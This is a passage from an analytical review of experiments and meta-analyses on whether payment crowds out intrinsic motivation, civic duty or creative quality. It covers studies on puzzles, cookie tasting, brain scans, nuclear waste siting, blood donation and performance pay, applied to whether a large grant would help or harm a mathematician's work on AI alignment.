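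Suppose that four experiments with payment for interesting tasks each find a *d* of −0.4, while two with payment for dull tasks and two with praise each find +0.3. The average of all eight is −0.05, so a reviewer could truthfully report either that rewards have almost no effect or that paying people for an interesting task reduces their interest by 0.4 standard deviations.

The measured effect of payment also depends on what the unpaid comparison group is told. A student who earns a dollar for beating a target also learns that she beat it. Comparing her with unpaid students who learn nothing about how they did measures the combined effect of the money and the good news, while comparing her with unpaid students who hear the same good news measures the effect of the money alone, which will look worse. A psychologist testing a theory needs to isolate the effect of the money, but an employer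 deciding whether to introduce a bonus may care more about the combined effect, because people who get bonuses usually also learn that they did well.

The two sides also categorized performance pay differently. *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, a new meta-analysis that Cameron, Banko and Pierce published in 2001, grouped rewards by how closely they depended on the level of performance. When the link was close, motivation stayed the same or rose. Deci and colleagues looked separately at experiments in which people could earn a reward for performance but got less than the maximum. The average effect on free-choice time in those experiments was −0.88, far larger than any in the table. This average came from only a handful of experiments, but it matters for bonus schemes because most of them pay some people less than the maximum.

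Both sides found that people later spend less free time on an interesting task if they expected a tangible reward merely for doing it. They disagree about how large the drop is and how easily an employer could avoid it. Cameron and Pierce were right that "rewards undermine motivation" is too broad, but a mathematician who loves her problem is closer to the cases Deci and colleagues wanted to isolate than to the average of all 96 experiments.

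### Small samples and disappointed expectations

A meta-analysis can be skewed by weaknesses in the experiments it combines. *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, 2022) reviewed more than 100 earlier tests. The typical sample was only 15 people, according to Madrian's interview with Esteves-Sorenson, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. With so few people, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance. If journals mostly publish such differences, the published effects will be too large on average. Esteves-Sorenson cites the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 published psychology experiments and confirmed only 36. Those experiments covered many subjects besides payment, so the result is a reason for caution but not a direct test of the payment research.

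Her other complaint is that no test reported all three relevant measures. Some reported time on the task, others the amount people produced, and others their speed. Suppose one student used to be paid for solving puzzles and another never was. Both now solve ten puzzles without pay, the first in 15 minutes and the second in 20. Judged by time, payment has damaged the first student's motivation, but judged by speed, it has improved her performance.

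This is a strong objection to citing such experiments as evidence that payment leads to worse work, but a weaker one to the original claim about interest, because people do tend to spend longer on things they enjoy. A student who rushes through ten puzzles and then picks up a magazine may well like puzzles less than one who takes her time.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce then ran their own field experiment. They recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies for what looked like ordinary market research. The only reward offered was more cookies, so the volunteers presumably liked them. At the start of the first session, some learned they would get 75 cents for each cookie they rated, and at the start of the second they learned the pay had ended. A control group worked unpaid in both sessions.

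While the pay lasted, the paid group rated 62% more cookies than the control group and worked 29% faster. After the pay ended, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. They spent a little less time on the task, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The results for amount, speed and how many people quit fit ordinary economics better than crowding out.

The ratings seem to have become sloppier after the pay stopped, although the evidence is only suggestive. Esteves-Sorenson's explanation is that people who expect pay and don't get it lose morale or retaliate. The same explanation could apply to Deci's experiments, because he told both the puzzle solvers and the headline writers that the money had run out. Some may have felt let down but still liked the task as much as before.

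Esteves-Sorenson and Broce removed the surprise for a third group by telling them at the outset that only the first session would be paid. Payment did not reduce this group's performance either. This is reassuring for a funder who offers a three-year contract with a fixed end date, but it doesn't prove that disappointment caused Deci's result. If disappointment fully explained that result, the volunteers who lost their pay without warning should have rated fewer cookies than the control group, and they didn't.

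Tasting cookies is also an odd substitute for solving puzzles. It takes little skill, so payment has less chance to affect how competent people feel, and appetite limits how long anyone will continue. The second session was also still work, whereas Deci watched what students did when they thought the work had paused. The experiment shows that the standard design does not reliably produce harm, but not that harm never occurs.

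Goswami and Urminsky (2017), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement*, asked how long the drop in interest lasts after payment ends. An experimenter who measures what people do in their free time only once can't tell a lasting loss of interest from a temporary one. Goswami and Urminsky had participants choose repeatedly between solving a maths problem and watching a short video, and paid them for the maths during only part of the experiment. When the pay stopped, participants initially chose the maths less often, but soon returned to their original level or exceeded it. Over the whole experiment, temporary pay led them to solve more problems.

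Goswami and Urminsky conclude that people wanted a break. The dip after payment ended was smaller when the problems were easier, as one would expect if people were tired. It was also smaller when the pay was higher, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which larger payments do more damage.

Fatigue explains the older results less easily, because Deci's students had at least a day between the paid session and the final one, and the nursery-school children had at least a week between the certificate and the free play. Maths problems may also have been a chore for many of Goswami and Urminsky's participants, who would then have had little interest to lose. Their experiment shows that a dip straight after payment is weak evidence of crowding out, but it doesn't show what happens to people who love the task.

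### Brain imaging

Murayama and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain in 2010. Their participants played an enjoyable game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch as close as possible to five seconds. One group earned money for each success in the first of two periods and nothing in the second, while a control group never earned money for success. The researchers compared brain activity after a success with activity after a failure. In the striatum and midbrain, areas that respond both to money and to news of a correct answer, this difference was larger in the paid group than in the control group during the first period, but smaller during the second. The paid group also engaged less with the task afterwards.

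Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, ran a similar experiment with 64 people. Participants counted the differences between two versions of a modern painting. Everyone first did 40 pairs without a reward. In the next 40, one group earned one euro for each correct answer, a second received praise, and a third got neither. After a break of 10 to 15 minutes, everyone did another 40 pairs without rewards.

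Activity in the striatum and midbrain again rose while people were earning money, but it did not fall below the control group's level afterwards. The number of correct answers did not differ reliably between the groups. After the pay ended, the formerly paid group showed more activity than the control group in a part of the prefrontal cortex that the researchers associate with effort. Albrecht and colleagues speculate that these people tried harder because they were grateful for the money.

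The painting task may have been too dull for payment to reduce people's interest in it, in which case the experiment doesn't undermine the 2010 result. Albrecht and colleagues accept this possibility, partly because their participants' brains responded only weakly to success before anyone was paid. But on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the task an average of 4.92 for fun, and the formerly paid group gave it 5.36. These ratings came at the end, so they can't show how much people liked the task beforehand. Researchers need to establish that a task is interesting before they see the results, because otherwise they can dismiss any experiment in which payment does no harm by calling the task boring.

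Albrecht and colleagues' design also had no free-choice period like Deci's. Participants had to work through 40 pairs while lying in a scanner, so it is hard to tell who would gladly have stopped and who would have carried on.

These scans are also an ambiguous measure of interest. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017) reviews evidence that curiosity depends on dopamine systems, which include areas that researchers commonly call the brain's reward network. A weaker response after payment stops might therefore mean that the person has lost interest in the stopwatch, or that an unpaid success feels less rewarding after a series of paid ones. Murayama and colleagues' behavioural result favours the first explanation, but the scans alone cannot distinguish between them.

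### How much interest people have at the start

If payment displaces interest, it should reduce interest most in people who start with the most. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, tested this on members of the general public. They measured how hard people worked at a task before, during and after an incentive, and sorted them by their initial motivation. Some were offered a low rate of pay for their output, some a high rate, and some a donation to charity.

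On average, the low pay rate raised performance as much as the high one. The gain came from people who had started with little motivation, and their motivation did not fall after payment ended. Among highly motivated people, pay did not raise performance, and the high rate strongly reduced their motivation once payment ended. The charity incentive neither increased effort nor crowded out motivation.

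Part of such a pattern could be a statistical artifact. People who do unusually well on a first measurement tend to do less well on the next, so a group selected for high scores will often appear to lose motivation. But this effect should have appeared in the charity group too, and the charity incentive had no crowding-out effect. The result therefore deserves some weight, although it comes from a single experiment and concerns a high rate per unit of output, not a large salary.

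This is the most worrying of the laboratory results for funders, because the mathematicians they most want to fund probably resemble the highly motivated group. It also seems to conflict with self-perception theory, which predicts that a long history of unpaid work should protect a person's interest. Both can be right if a mathematician's interest is protected by her six years of unpaid work on evenings and weekends, and not by keenness alone, since someone can be very keen on a laboratory task she first saw half an hour ago.

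People with little initial interest seem less likely to lose it after being paid. Promberger and Marteau looked at payments for healthy behaviour, which usually go to people who are not doing much of it. In one experiment, students who had received money for going to the gym went more often than a control group even after the money stopped. In another, children who got stickers for trying a vegetable ate more of it than any other group, and liked it as much as children who had tasted it without a reward. A review of 19 trials found that paying smokers to quit worked while the payments lasted. Afterwards the paid and unpaid groups did about equally well, although in the largest trial the paid group was still doing better after 15 months.

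Promberger and Marteau conclude that there is no good reason to expect crowding out where people start from a low level. They add that hardly anyone does the activities in these trials purely for fun, so the trials don't test the psychologists' original hypothesis. The trials do suggest that payment could give a mathematician who has never thought about alignment a reason to start. She might then find that she likes it, as some of the students presumably did with the gym.

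### From a puzzle to a career

A puzzle experiment can show that payment causes a loss of interest, because the experimenter chooses at random who gets paid. Researchers can rarely establish this from career data, since people who accept large offers differ in many ways from people who refuse them. However, it is difficult to apply the laboratory result to careers.

The size of the effect cannot be applied directly to scientists' work. A *d* of −0.34 means a drop of 0.34 standard deviations, based on the variation between people doing one particular task. If the time mathematicians spend on a favourite side problem had a standard deviation of five hours a week, the same *d* would mean a loss of 1.7 hours a week. If the standard deviation were one hour, the loss would be about 20 minutes. Experiments on Soma puzzles do not show which figure is closer to the truth, or whether *d* would be the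 same for mathematicians.

Most of the experiments also compare people who are paid with people who are not, whereas the mathematician already has a salary and the foundation is offering her a much larger one. If being paid at all does the damage, her university salary did it years ago, and the foundation's money may add little. The foundation has more to worry about if the damage grows with the amount. Dorner and Lancsar's comparison of a high rate with a low one is closest to this choice, but neither rate was large enough to change anyone's life.

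A student in a laboratory can put down the puzzle and pick up a magazine without losing anything. A mathematician who drops a problem after three years gives up expertise, unfinished papers and colleagues who expect her to continue. She might keep working on it with less pleasure than before, or stop because she has to earn a living elsewhere, even though she is still interested.

For a mathematician on a three-year contract, the equivalent of Deci's eight-minute free-choice period would be the fourth year, when she is free to work on whatever she likes. A closer test would be to give large salary supplements to randomly chosen researchers, tell them from the start when the money will end, and record what they choose to work on a year after it ends.

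## Field experiments on paying for civic and moral acts

Advocates of AI alignment often describe the work as a duty as well as an interesting problem, so the mathematician may take it up for prosocial reasons. We can learn little from experiments with puzzles about whether five million dollars would weaken those reasons. Economists have looked for crowding out in acts that people do partly because they think they should, such as giving blood or collecting for charity. Most of these studies measure what people do while the money is still on offer, so activity falls only if the loss of motivation outweighs the added incentive from the money.

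### Paying residents to accept nuclear waste

In the early 1990s the Swiss authorities were looking for a place to store low- and medium-level radioactive waste. For *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people in central Switzerland, where there was a likely site, how they would vote at a town meeting if parliament decided to build the storage facility in their community. About 51% said they would accept it. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, ranging from roughly $2,000 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to about 25%. When the interviewers raised the offer by a third to a half, only one person who had refused changed their mind.

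Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the fall to a loss of civic duty. In their view, some residents would have accepted the waste because it had to go somewhere, but no longer saw this as a contribution once they were offered payment. Another explanation is that the offer of thousands of dollars a year frightened residents, who may have suspected that the government knew something about the site that they didn't.

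Either explanation could account for the fall. Suppose a resident values the harm of living near the site at $5,000 a year and the satisfaction of doing her duty at $6,000, so she accepts without pay. She is then offered $2,000. If the offer removes her sense of duty, she refuses because $2,000 is less than the $5,000 of harm. If it instead makes her fear the site more, so that she now puts the harm at $8,500, she refuses because her duty and the money together are worth only $8,000.

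The two explanations imply different responses when the offer rises to $3,000. The resident who has lost her sense of duty still refuses, but the frightened one now weighs $9,000 against $8,500 and should accept, unless the larger sum frightens her further. Almost nobody switched, so lost duty fits the answers a little better. When asked directly, few residents said that a larger payment meant a more dangerous site. That is some evidence against the fear explanation, although people don't always know what shaped their answers.

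A more basic weakness of the survey is that nobody received any money or waste. The same people also answered both questions, so some may have changed their answer just because they had more time to think.

Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents about a repository for high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Yearly rebates of $1,000 or $3,000 did not significantly reduce opposition, but they did not clearly increase it either. Residents' answers depended on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and their view of the risk depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy. A 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin had given limited evidence that incentives could raise local support.

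A foundation would want to know which explanation is right. If a large offer made a mathematician suspicious of the work, people in the field could reassure her, but they could not restore a sense of duty that the money had removed.

### When a small payment is worse than none

Unlike the Swiss sums, which were large but hypothetical, the payments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) were small but real. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini paid 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each to take a test of 50 questions from a university entrance exam. They divided the students into four groups and promised three of the groups an additional sum for each correct answer. The working paper, *Pay Enough* (1998), lists each student's results.

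| Pay per correct answer | Average correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

At the lowest rate, a student with a perfect score would have earned 5 shekels on top of the 60 she already had. Students on this rate got about five fewer answers right than students with no incentive, while those on the two higher rates got about six more. Raising the rate from 1 shekel to 3 made no further difference.

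The harm from the small payment is the most famous part of the result and also the least certain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eight students on the lowest rate answered nothing correctly, compared with four in the group with no incentive. Among students who got at least 16 right, the two groups averaged 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Differences in ability or effort mattered at least as much as pay. In a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the typical students at any two pay levels differed by at most 13 answers, which was also the gap between a fairly weak and a fairly strong student on the 1-shekel rate.

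Gneezy and Rustichini also studied a civic act, collecting for charity. On donation days in Israel, teenage pupils go from door to door in pairs. The experimenters told 90 pairs that the cause was important and that everyone would learn how much each pair had collected. They also promised some pairs a share of what they raised.

| Pair's share of the collection | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing (of 30) |
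|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 |
| 1% | 154 | 9 |
| 10% | 219 | 2 |

The pairs on 1% stood to earn about a shekel and a half. Again the difference from the unpaid pairs was only marginally significant, and many of the pairs on 1% seem to have made no effort. But the keenest pupils also made less effort. The ten best pairs on 1% collected an average of 316 shekels, compared with 439 for the ten best unpaid pairs, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The pairs on 10% collected about as much as the unpaid ones, so the charity would have gained nothing by paying them.

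In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents came late to Israeli day-care centres after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. Lateness did not fall back to its earlier level when the centres removed the fine.

People who set incentives don't seem to expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer by a test-taker and could give the test-taker a tenth of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay. Based on the averages above, an employer would have earned about 28 shekels without paying the incentive and about 21 after paying it.

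Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of money changes what people believe they are taking part in. Once people see it as a paid job, they weigh the pay against the effort, and a tenth of a shekel is poor pay. They add that a payment can be reasonable in size and still seem too small compared with what else is at stake. Their example is a professor who gets a smaller office and an extra $200 a month as compensation, and who might have minded less without the money. The mathematician could react the same way to an extra $50,000 for leaving a problem she has worked on for six years.

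Dessi and Rustichini (2011) later compared explanations for the pattern. They favour one close to this, in which the offer fills in something the original arrangement left open, over the idea that the offer reveals something about the task or the person. They also found that strong monetary incentives did not crowd out intrinsic motivation, though these could draw "too much" effort from people who were already very keen. This seems to conflict with Dorner and Lancsar's finding that a high rate of pay reduced such people's later motivation. The two results may apply at different times, because a person can work too hard while being paid and lose interest afterwards.

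### Blood donation

Titmuss's claim about blood is the best-known example of crowding out, but Frey and Jegen, who support the theory, write that he could offer no serious empirical evidence for it. Solow and Arrow doubted the claim because they assumed that a price adds to a donor's altruism without reducing it. In 1973 Thomas Ireland and James Koch asked a class of economics students whether they would give blood at various prices, and fewer said yes at the lowest price than for nothing. The students were only filling in a questionnaire and didn't have to act on their answers.

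Mellström and Johannesson used real offers in an experiment published in 2008 as *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*. They worked with a hospital in Gothenburg, Sweden, where the rules forbid paying donors. Their 262 participants were students who had not given blood in the previous five years. After a nurse explained how donation works, the researchers randomly divided the students into three groups and gave each student a written offer to take the health examination that new donors must pass. They offered the first group no money and the second 50 kronor (about $7) for taking the examination. The third group could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

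| Share agreeing to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, or the same to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | About a third | About a third | About a third |

The differences in the whole sample could be due to chance, but those among women were statistically significant. Payment cut the number of women willing to become blood donors by almost half. Mellström and Johannesson conclude that Titmuss was right about women but not about men.

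That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The researchers had not planned to compare the sexes, and dividing a sample after seeing the results can easily turn up an apparent effect in one group by chance. When they controlled for the students' subjects, the fall among women was only marginally significant, as was the difference between women and men. Women did show the same pattern in all three faculties where the researchers recruited, which supports the conclusion. Another limitation is that the students agreed only to an examination, not to give blood, although most people in Gothenburg who pass one go on to donate.

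The charity option is the more informative part of the experiment. It gave students no new use for the money, since a student who got 50 kronor could have donated it herself. If payment had simply weakened her wish to help, the option should not have restored it. Yet 53% of the women agreed when they had the option, and 20 of those 26 gave the money away. Mellström and Johannesson think this fits image motivation, since a woman who chooses the charity shows that she isn't there for the money. Nobody who was offered only cash cited the payment as a reason for refusing, but people seldom admit to worrying about how they look.

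Joan Costa-Font and his co-authors, writing for VoxEU, say that survey data from across Europe extend the Swedish result. In those data, people who favoured paying donors were less likely to have given blood. This is weak support, because people who already give without payment don't need to be paid, and their opinion of payment doesn't show what they would do if offered it.

The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim tested rewards on a far larger scale with the American Red Cross and found the opposite. Their 2012 paper combined records of nearly 14,000 blood drives with a field experiment. Rewards brought in more donors, and more valuable rewards brought in more still. The share of people who were ineligible to donate did not rise, which is some evidence against Titmuss's other fear, that payment would lower the quality of the blood. But a good part of the increase came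 from people who would otherwise have given at a neighbouring drive that offered no reward.

In a further experiment, published in 2014, the same researchers offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. The offers made people more likely to donate, and cards of higher value had a larger effect. The cards had no long-term effect on donation, positive or negative.

These trials deserve more weight than the Swedish experiment as evidence about blood drives, because they were much larger and recorded actual donations. The Swedish result could still be real, since the circumstances differed. A gift card is easier to see as a thank-you than cash is, and American blood drives had long given out small presents such as T-shirts, whereas the offer in Gothenburg broke with a national rule against payment. The Swedish students were also deciding whether to become donors at all, much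 as a mathematician who has never worked on alignment would be deciding whether to start. A researcher who already works on alignment for a modest salary is more like the regular American donor.

### Payment in public and in private

If people avoid payment because of how it looks, payment should discourage them only when others can see it. Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested this in an experiment published in 2009. They asked 161 Princeton undergraduates to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes, and gave money to a charity for each pair of presses. The rate was one cent for each of the first 200 pairs and fell in steps after that. Some students, chosen at random, also earned the same amount for themselves. Some students worked in private, while others knew that at the end they would have to tell everyone in the room which charity they had worked for, how much they had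 raised, and whether they had also earned money for themselves.

For students working for the American Red Cross, which nearly everyone at Princeton approved of, the average number of pairs was as follows.

| | No personal pay | Personal pay |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 517 | 737 |
| In public | 900 | 814 |

Payment raised effort by 43% in private. In public, effort fell slightly with payment, but the fall could be due to chance. An audience added 383 pairs when students were unpaid but only 77 when they were paid, presumably because nobody could tell whether the paid students were working for the Red Cross or for themselves.

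Payment might have failed to increase effort in public because students there were already pressing keys as fast as they could, but the experimenters checked for a physical limit and concluded that it didn't explain the result. Students might also have worked harder in public just to show that they were good at pressing keys. To test this, the experimenters assigned other students the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton students disliked, as their charity. An audience did not make these students work harder, and pay again increased effort only in private.

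This is the clearest evidence for the image model, because the amount of money was the same in both settings and only the audience changed. The harm was limited, since payment in public brought no net benefit but did not reliably leave the charity with less. The sums were also tiny. A student earned $3.50 for the first 600 pairs and very little after that, so anyone worried about looking greedy gave up almost nothing by slowing down.

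### Size, visibility and gifts

Fuster and Meier (2010) note in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives* that private incentives have raised contributions to good causes in some situations and crowded them out in others. The amount of money explains part of the difference. Test-takers and charity collectors did worse for a token payment and recovered when the payment was larger, and the Red Cross got more blood for a $15 card than for a $5 one. But $15 was enough there, while thousands of dollars a year failed in Switzerland. The effect seems to depend on how the sum compares with what people think they are giving up. A blood donor gives up an hour, but a resident who fears for her grandchildren may find any sum insulting.

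No one in these experiments could gain a life-changing amount of real money. Students in Haifa could earn at most 150 shekels for correct answers. The results are a good reason not to offer an established mathematician a token bonus for working on alignment, but they don't show what she would do for five million dollars.

Unlike half of the Princeton students, she could not keep such an offer private. Her colleagues, whose opinion she cares about most, would hear of it. Publicity does not always make payment reduce effort, though. The pupils in Israel knew that others would see what they had collected, and those paid a 10% commission still collected about as much as those paid nothing. It would have helped them if their neighbours knew about the collecting but not the commission.

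Payment also did less harm when people could still treat the act as a gift. The Swedish women could give the money away, and the American donors could take their card as thanks. A foundation could copy the Swedish design by letting the mathematician direct part of her five million to students or a research institute. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, turning down money can backfire because others see it as vain. The Swedish result suggests that this is less likely when the payer offers everyone the choice, though the women gave up only $7, which is much easier than giving up a million.

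Frey (2017), in *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out*, concludes more broadly that governments and charities that rely on volunteers should be very careful about tying pay to performance. The results from the charity collectors support this, since the 1% commission did harm and the 10% commission brought no gain. His warning applies less to a fixed salary for alignment research, which doesn't pay for each good deed separately. Volunteers can also do without the money, because giving blood takes only an afternoon, while a mathematician can't spend three years on alignment unless someone covers her living costs.

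## Studies of pay and the quality of difficult work

The foundation in the mathematician's case wants good work during the three years it pays for, so it loses out if payment makes that work worse, even if she stays interested in the problem. Many people expect payment to have this effect. *Pay for Performance* (2021) recounts that Daniel Pink, in one of the ten most popular TED talks, claimed that conditional rewards improve performance only on the simplest tasks. The article itself concludes that pay does harm only under specific conditions, most of which are uncommon in organisations.

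### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews that pool studies of pay and performance have found effects ranging from a small loss to a large gain. Critics of performance pay often cite a 2010 review by Antoinette Weibel, Katja Rost and Margit Osterloh, which found that financial incentives slightly lowered performance on interesting tasks. Jenkins and colleagues had found a large gain in 1998. *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?* (Kim, Gerhart and Fang, 2022) combined the studies from both reviews with others and found that pay helped about equally on interesting and dull tasks. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) found a smaller gain across 116 studies of individual incentives. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) pooled 44 studies from economics journals and found almost no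 effect.

| Review | Tasks | Average effect of pay (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and colleagues | Interesting | +0.79 |
| Weibel and colleagues | Interesting | −0.13 |
| Kim and colleagues | Interesting | +0.58 |
| Kim and colleagues | Dull | +0.52 |
| Garbers and Konradt | All | +0.32 |
| Cala and colleagues | All | About +0.04 |

Weibel and colleagues' negative result seems to depend on which studies they included, since it disappeared when Kim and colleagues used a larger set. The difference between Kim and colleagues' results and Cala and colleagues' is harder to explain. Laboratory experiments supplied 83% of the estimates in Kim and colleagues' review but only 23% in Cala and colleagues', which found that pay worked better in the laboratory. But Garbers and Konradt found slightly larger effects in the field, so the setting can't be the whole explanation.

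Cala and colleagues were also the first to correct for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report some results and leave out others. They put all 1,568 estimates on a common scale, the partial correlation, which measures how closely pay and performance go together after allowing for other factors. The average was 0.046. As with the small puzzle experiments, selective reporting should make the least precise studies show the largest effects. The simplest correction fits a line through the estimates:

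reported effect = 0.032 + 0.319 × standard error

The standard error, which measures how imprecise an estimate is, averaged 0.045 here, so imprecision accounts for about 0.014 of the average effect. That leaves 0.032 for a perfectly precise study. Most of their other methods gave about 0.02. (The table doubles this figure, which roughly converts a small correlation into standard deviations when half of the participants are paid.) They also counted the results closest to the usual threshold for a statistically significant positive effect, and found 29 just above it and only 4 just below.

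The bias in these economics journals favours the result that most economists expect, that pay works. Psychologists who expect payment to do harm could produce the opposite bias, so small, selectively published experiments could distort the evidence on either side of the dispute.

Cala and colleagues' average is still a poor guide to how pay affects research. Only 147 of their estimates concern performance at work, and the rest concern school grades, games and good deeds such as giving blood. The average is also a partial correlation, which doesn't measure how much extra output the money bought. If everyone in a factory makes almost exactly 100 parts a day, a bonus that raises this to 101 will produce a large correlation and very little extra output.

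Their results don't fit crowding out well either, which predicts that pay does worst on interesting tasks. Before correction, the average was 0.069 for appealing tasks and 0.025 for unappealing ones, and the difference became negligible when they allowed for other features of the studies. They point out in VoxEU that people disagree about which tasks are interesting, which would blur any difference. They also suggest that thinking about a reward may distract people from a task whether or not they enjoy it.

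The reviews differ on how much pay helps, but they give little reason to expect it to worsen people's work on average. An average effect near zero could still combine gains in some kinds of work with losses in others.

### Quality and quantity

A funder who hires a mathematician wants a few good ideas, so getting more papers could be worthless. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 studies from schools, workplaces and sport. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when the reward depended directly on performance.

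This second result could occur without anyone losing interest, even though it resembles crowding out. Suppose a keen mathematician proves six lemmas a month and a bored one proves two. A bonus per lemma might raise the bored one's output to six and leave the keen one's unchanged. Interest would then no longer predict output, although both would be as interested as before. In addition, the link between interest and quality is a correlation, and part of it may arise because people enjoy what they are good at.

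Reviews that measure the effect of pay on quality have conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found that incentives helped quality less than quantity, especially on interesting tasks. Garbers and Konradt found a larger effect on quality (0.39) than on quantity (0.28). They also found a below-average effect on less complex tasks, the opposite of what Pink's claim implies. "Quality" in such studies can mean little more than making few errors, so these averages are weak evidence of how pay affects whether a proof contains a new idea.

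Pay can also lower quality when people had little interest in the work to begin with. For *Hidden Benefits of Reward*, Kvaløy, Nieken and Schöttner (2013) hired 143 students in Bonn to copy data from ice hockey reports into a spreadsheet. All of them got 20 euros, and some also got a piece rate of 10 cents per report. The piece rate slightly reduced output and led to more mistakes. Other students got instructions with a few added sentences telling them that they were competent and diligent and that the data were for a large research project. Among these students, the piece rate raised output and improved accuracy.

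Copying hockey results is presumably dull, so a loss of enjoyment probably doesn't explain the mistakes. The students may have thought 10 cents was a poor rate, or taken it as a sign that the experimenter didn't trust them to work hard. The second explanation fits Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people read an offer of payment as information, since the encouraging words would have changed what the offer seemed to mean.

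### Poems, paintings and rewards for originality

The best-known evidence that money harms creative work comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile. In an experiment published in 1985, she asked 72 people seriously involved in creative writing to write two short poems. Between the poems, some ranked intrinsic reasons for writing, such as the pleasure of expressing themselves. Others ranked extrinsic reasons, such as the financial security a bestseller can bring, and a control group read a story. Poets then judged the poems without knowing which group each writer was in. The groups had started out about equal, but the writers who ranked extrinsic reasons wrote less creative second poems.

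A few minutes' thought had this effect even on experienced writers. But Amabile didn't offer them money for a better poem, so she tested the effect of thinking about rewards, not of receiving them. The effect might also fade within the hour. A mathematician with a guaranteed salary may think about money less often than one worried about her rent.

Amabile and two colleagues later compared commissioned and non-commissioned works from each of more than twenty professional artists. Judges who didn't know which were which rated the commissioned works as less creative but technically just as good. The artists had often felt constrained by what the client wanted, and they tended to produce more creative work on commissions they found enabling.

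This comparison is closer to the mathematician's situation, since the artists made a living from their work. But nobody assigned commissions at random, and an artist may save her boldest ideas for herself. Artists also sell uncommissioned work, so both kinds could earn money. The main difference was that a client had asked for the commissioned work and could object to it, so the study is better evidence about control than about pay. A foundation that pays the mathematician to prove a particular conjecture is acting like a client, while one that pays her to work on whatever she thinks is most important in alignment is closer to a client who lets the artist decide what to make.

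The effect of a reward on creativity also depends on what people have to do to earn it. In 2012, Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi pooled 60 studies of rewards and creativity. When the reward depended on being creative, people tended to be more creative, particularly if they received useful feedback and had some choice in how they worked. When it depended only on finishing the task or performing well in some general sense, they tended to be slightly less creative.

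People may have been doing only what they were paid for. Someone who earns money for each finished drawing has no financial reason to spend an extra hour on an unusual one, even if she enjoys drawing as much as ever. Paying for originality is harder outside a laboratory, because recognising it can take much longer. Judges can rate a collage the afternoon it is made, but mathematicians may need ten years to see which of two approaches to a problem was the important one.

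### Paying for success after early failure

Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso tested a contract designed for this problem in an experiment published in 2013. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose the location, price and recipe. At the start they received a previous manager's strategy, which made a reasonable profit. They could stay close to it or try something different. The most profitable strategy was at another location, and finding it meant trying alternatives, many of which lost money.

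Ederer and Manso gave participants one of three contracts. The first paid a fixed wage per round. The second paid half the profits from all 20 rounds. The third, the exploration contract, paid half the profits from only the last ten rounds.

An invented example shows why the third contract encourages people to explore. Suppose the old strategy earns 100 per round. A manager who explores for the first ten rounds earns only 60 in each. She then has an even chance of finding a strategy that earns 200 per round. If she doesn't find one, she goes back to the old strategy.

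| | Keeps the old strategy | Explores and succeeds | Explores and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, rounds 1–10 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Profit, rounds 11–20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Her pay: half of all profits | 1,000 | 1,300 | 800 |
| Her pay: half of later profits | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

If the manager gets half of all profits, she earns 1,050 on average by exploring, or 1,000 for certain if she doesn't. A cautious manager may well take the 1,000. Under the exploration contract, she gets at least 500 whatever she does and may get 1,000 if she explores, so exploring can't reduce her pay. Exploring is also better for the stand's owner, because it raises average total profit from 2,000 to 2,100. With a fixed wage, the manager earns the same in every case and has no financial reason to explore or not to.

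The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. By the last round, about 80% of those on the exploration contract were selling at the best location, compared with about 60% on the fixed wage and 40% on a share of all profits. Sharing all profits therefore led to less exploration than a fixed wage, as critics of performance pay would expect. But the exploration contract also paid for results, so the harm came from the timing of the rewards and can be explained without crowding out.

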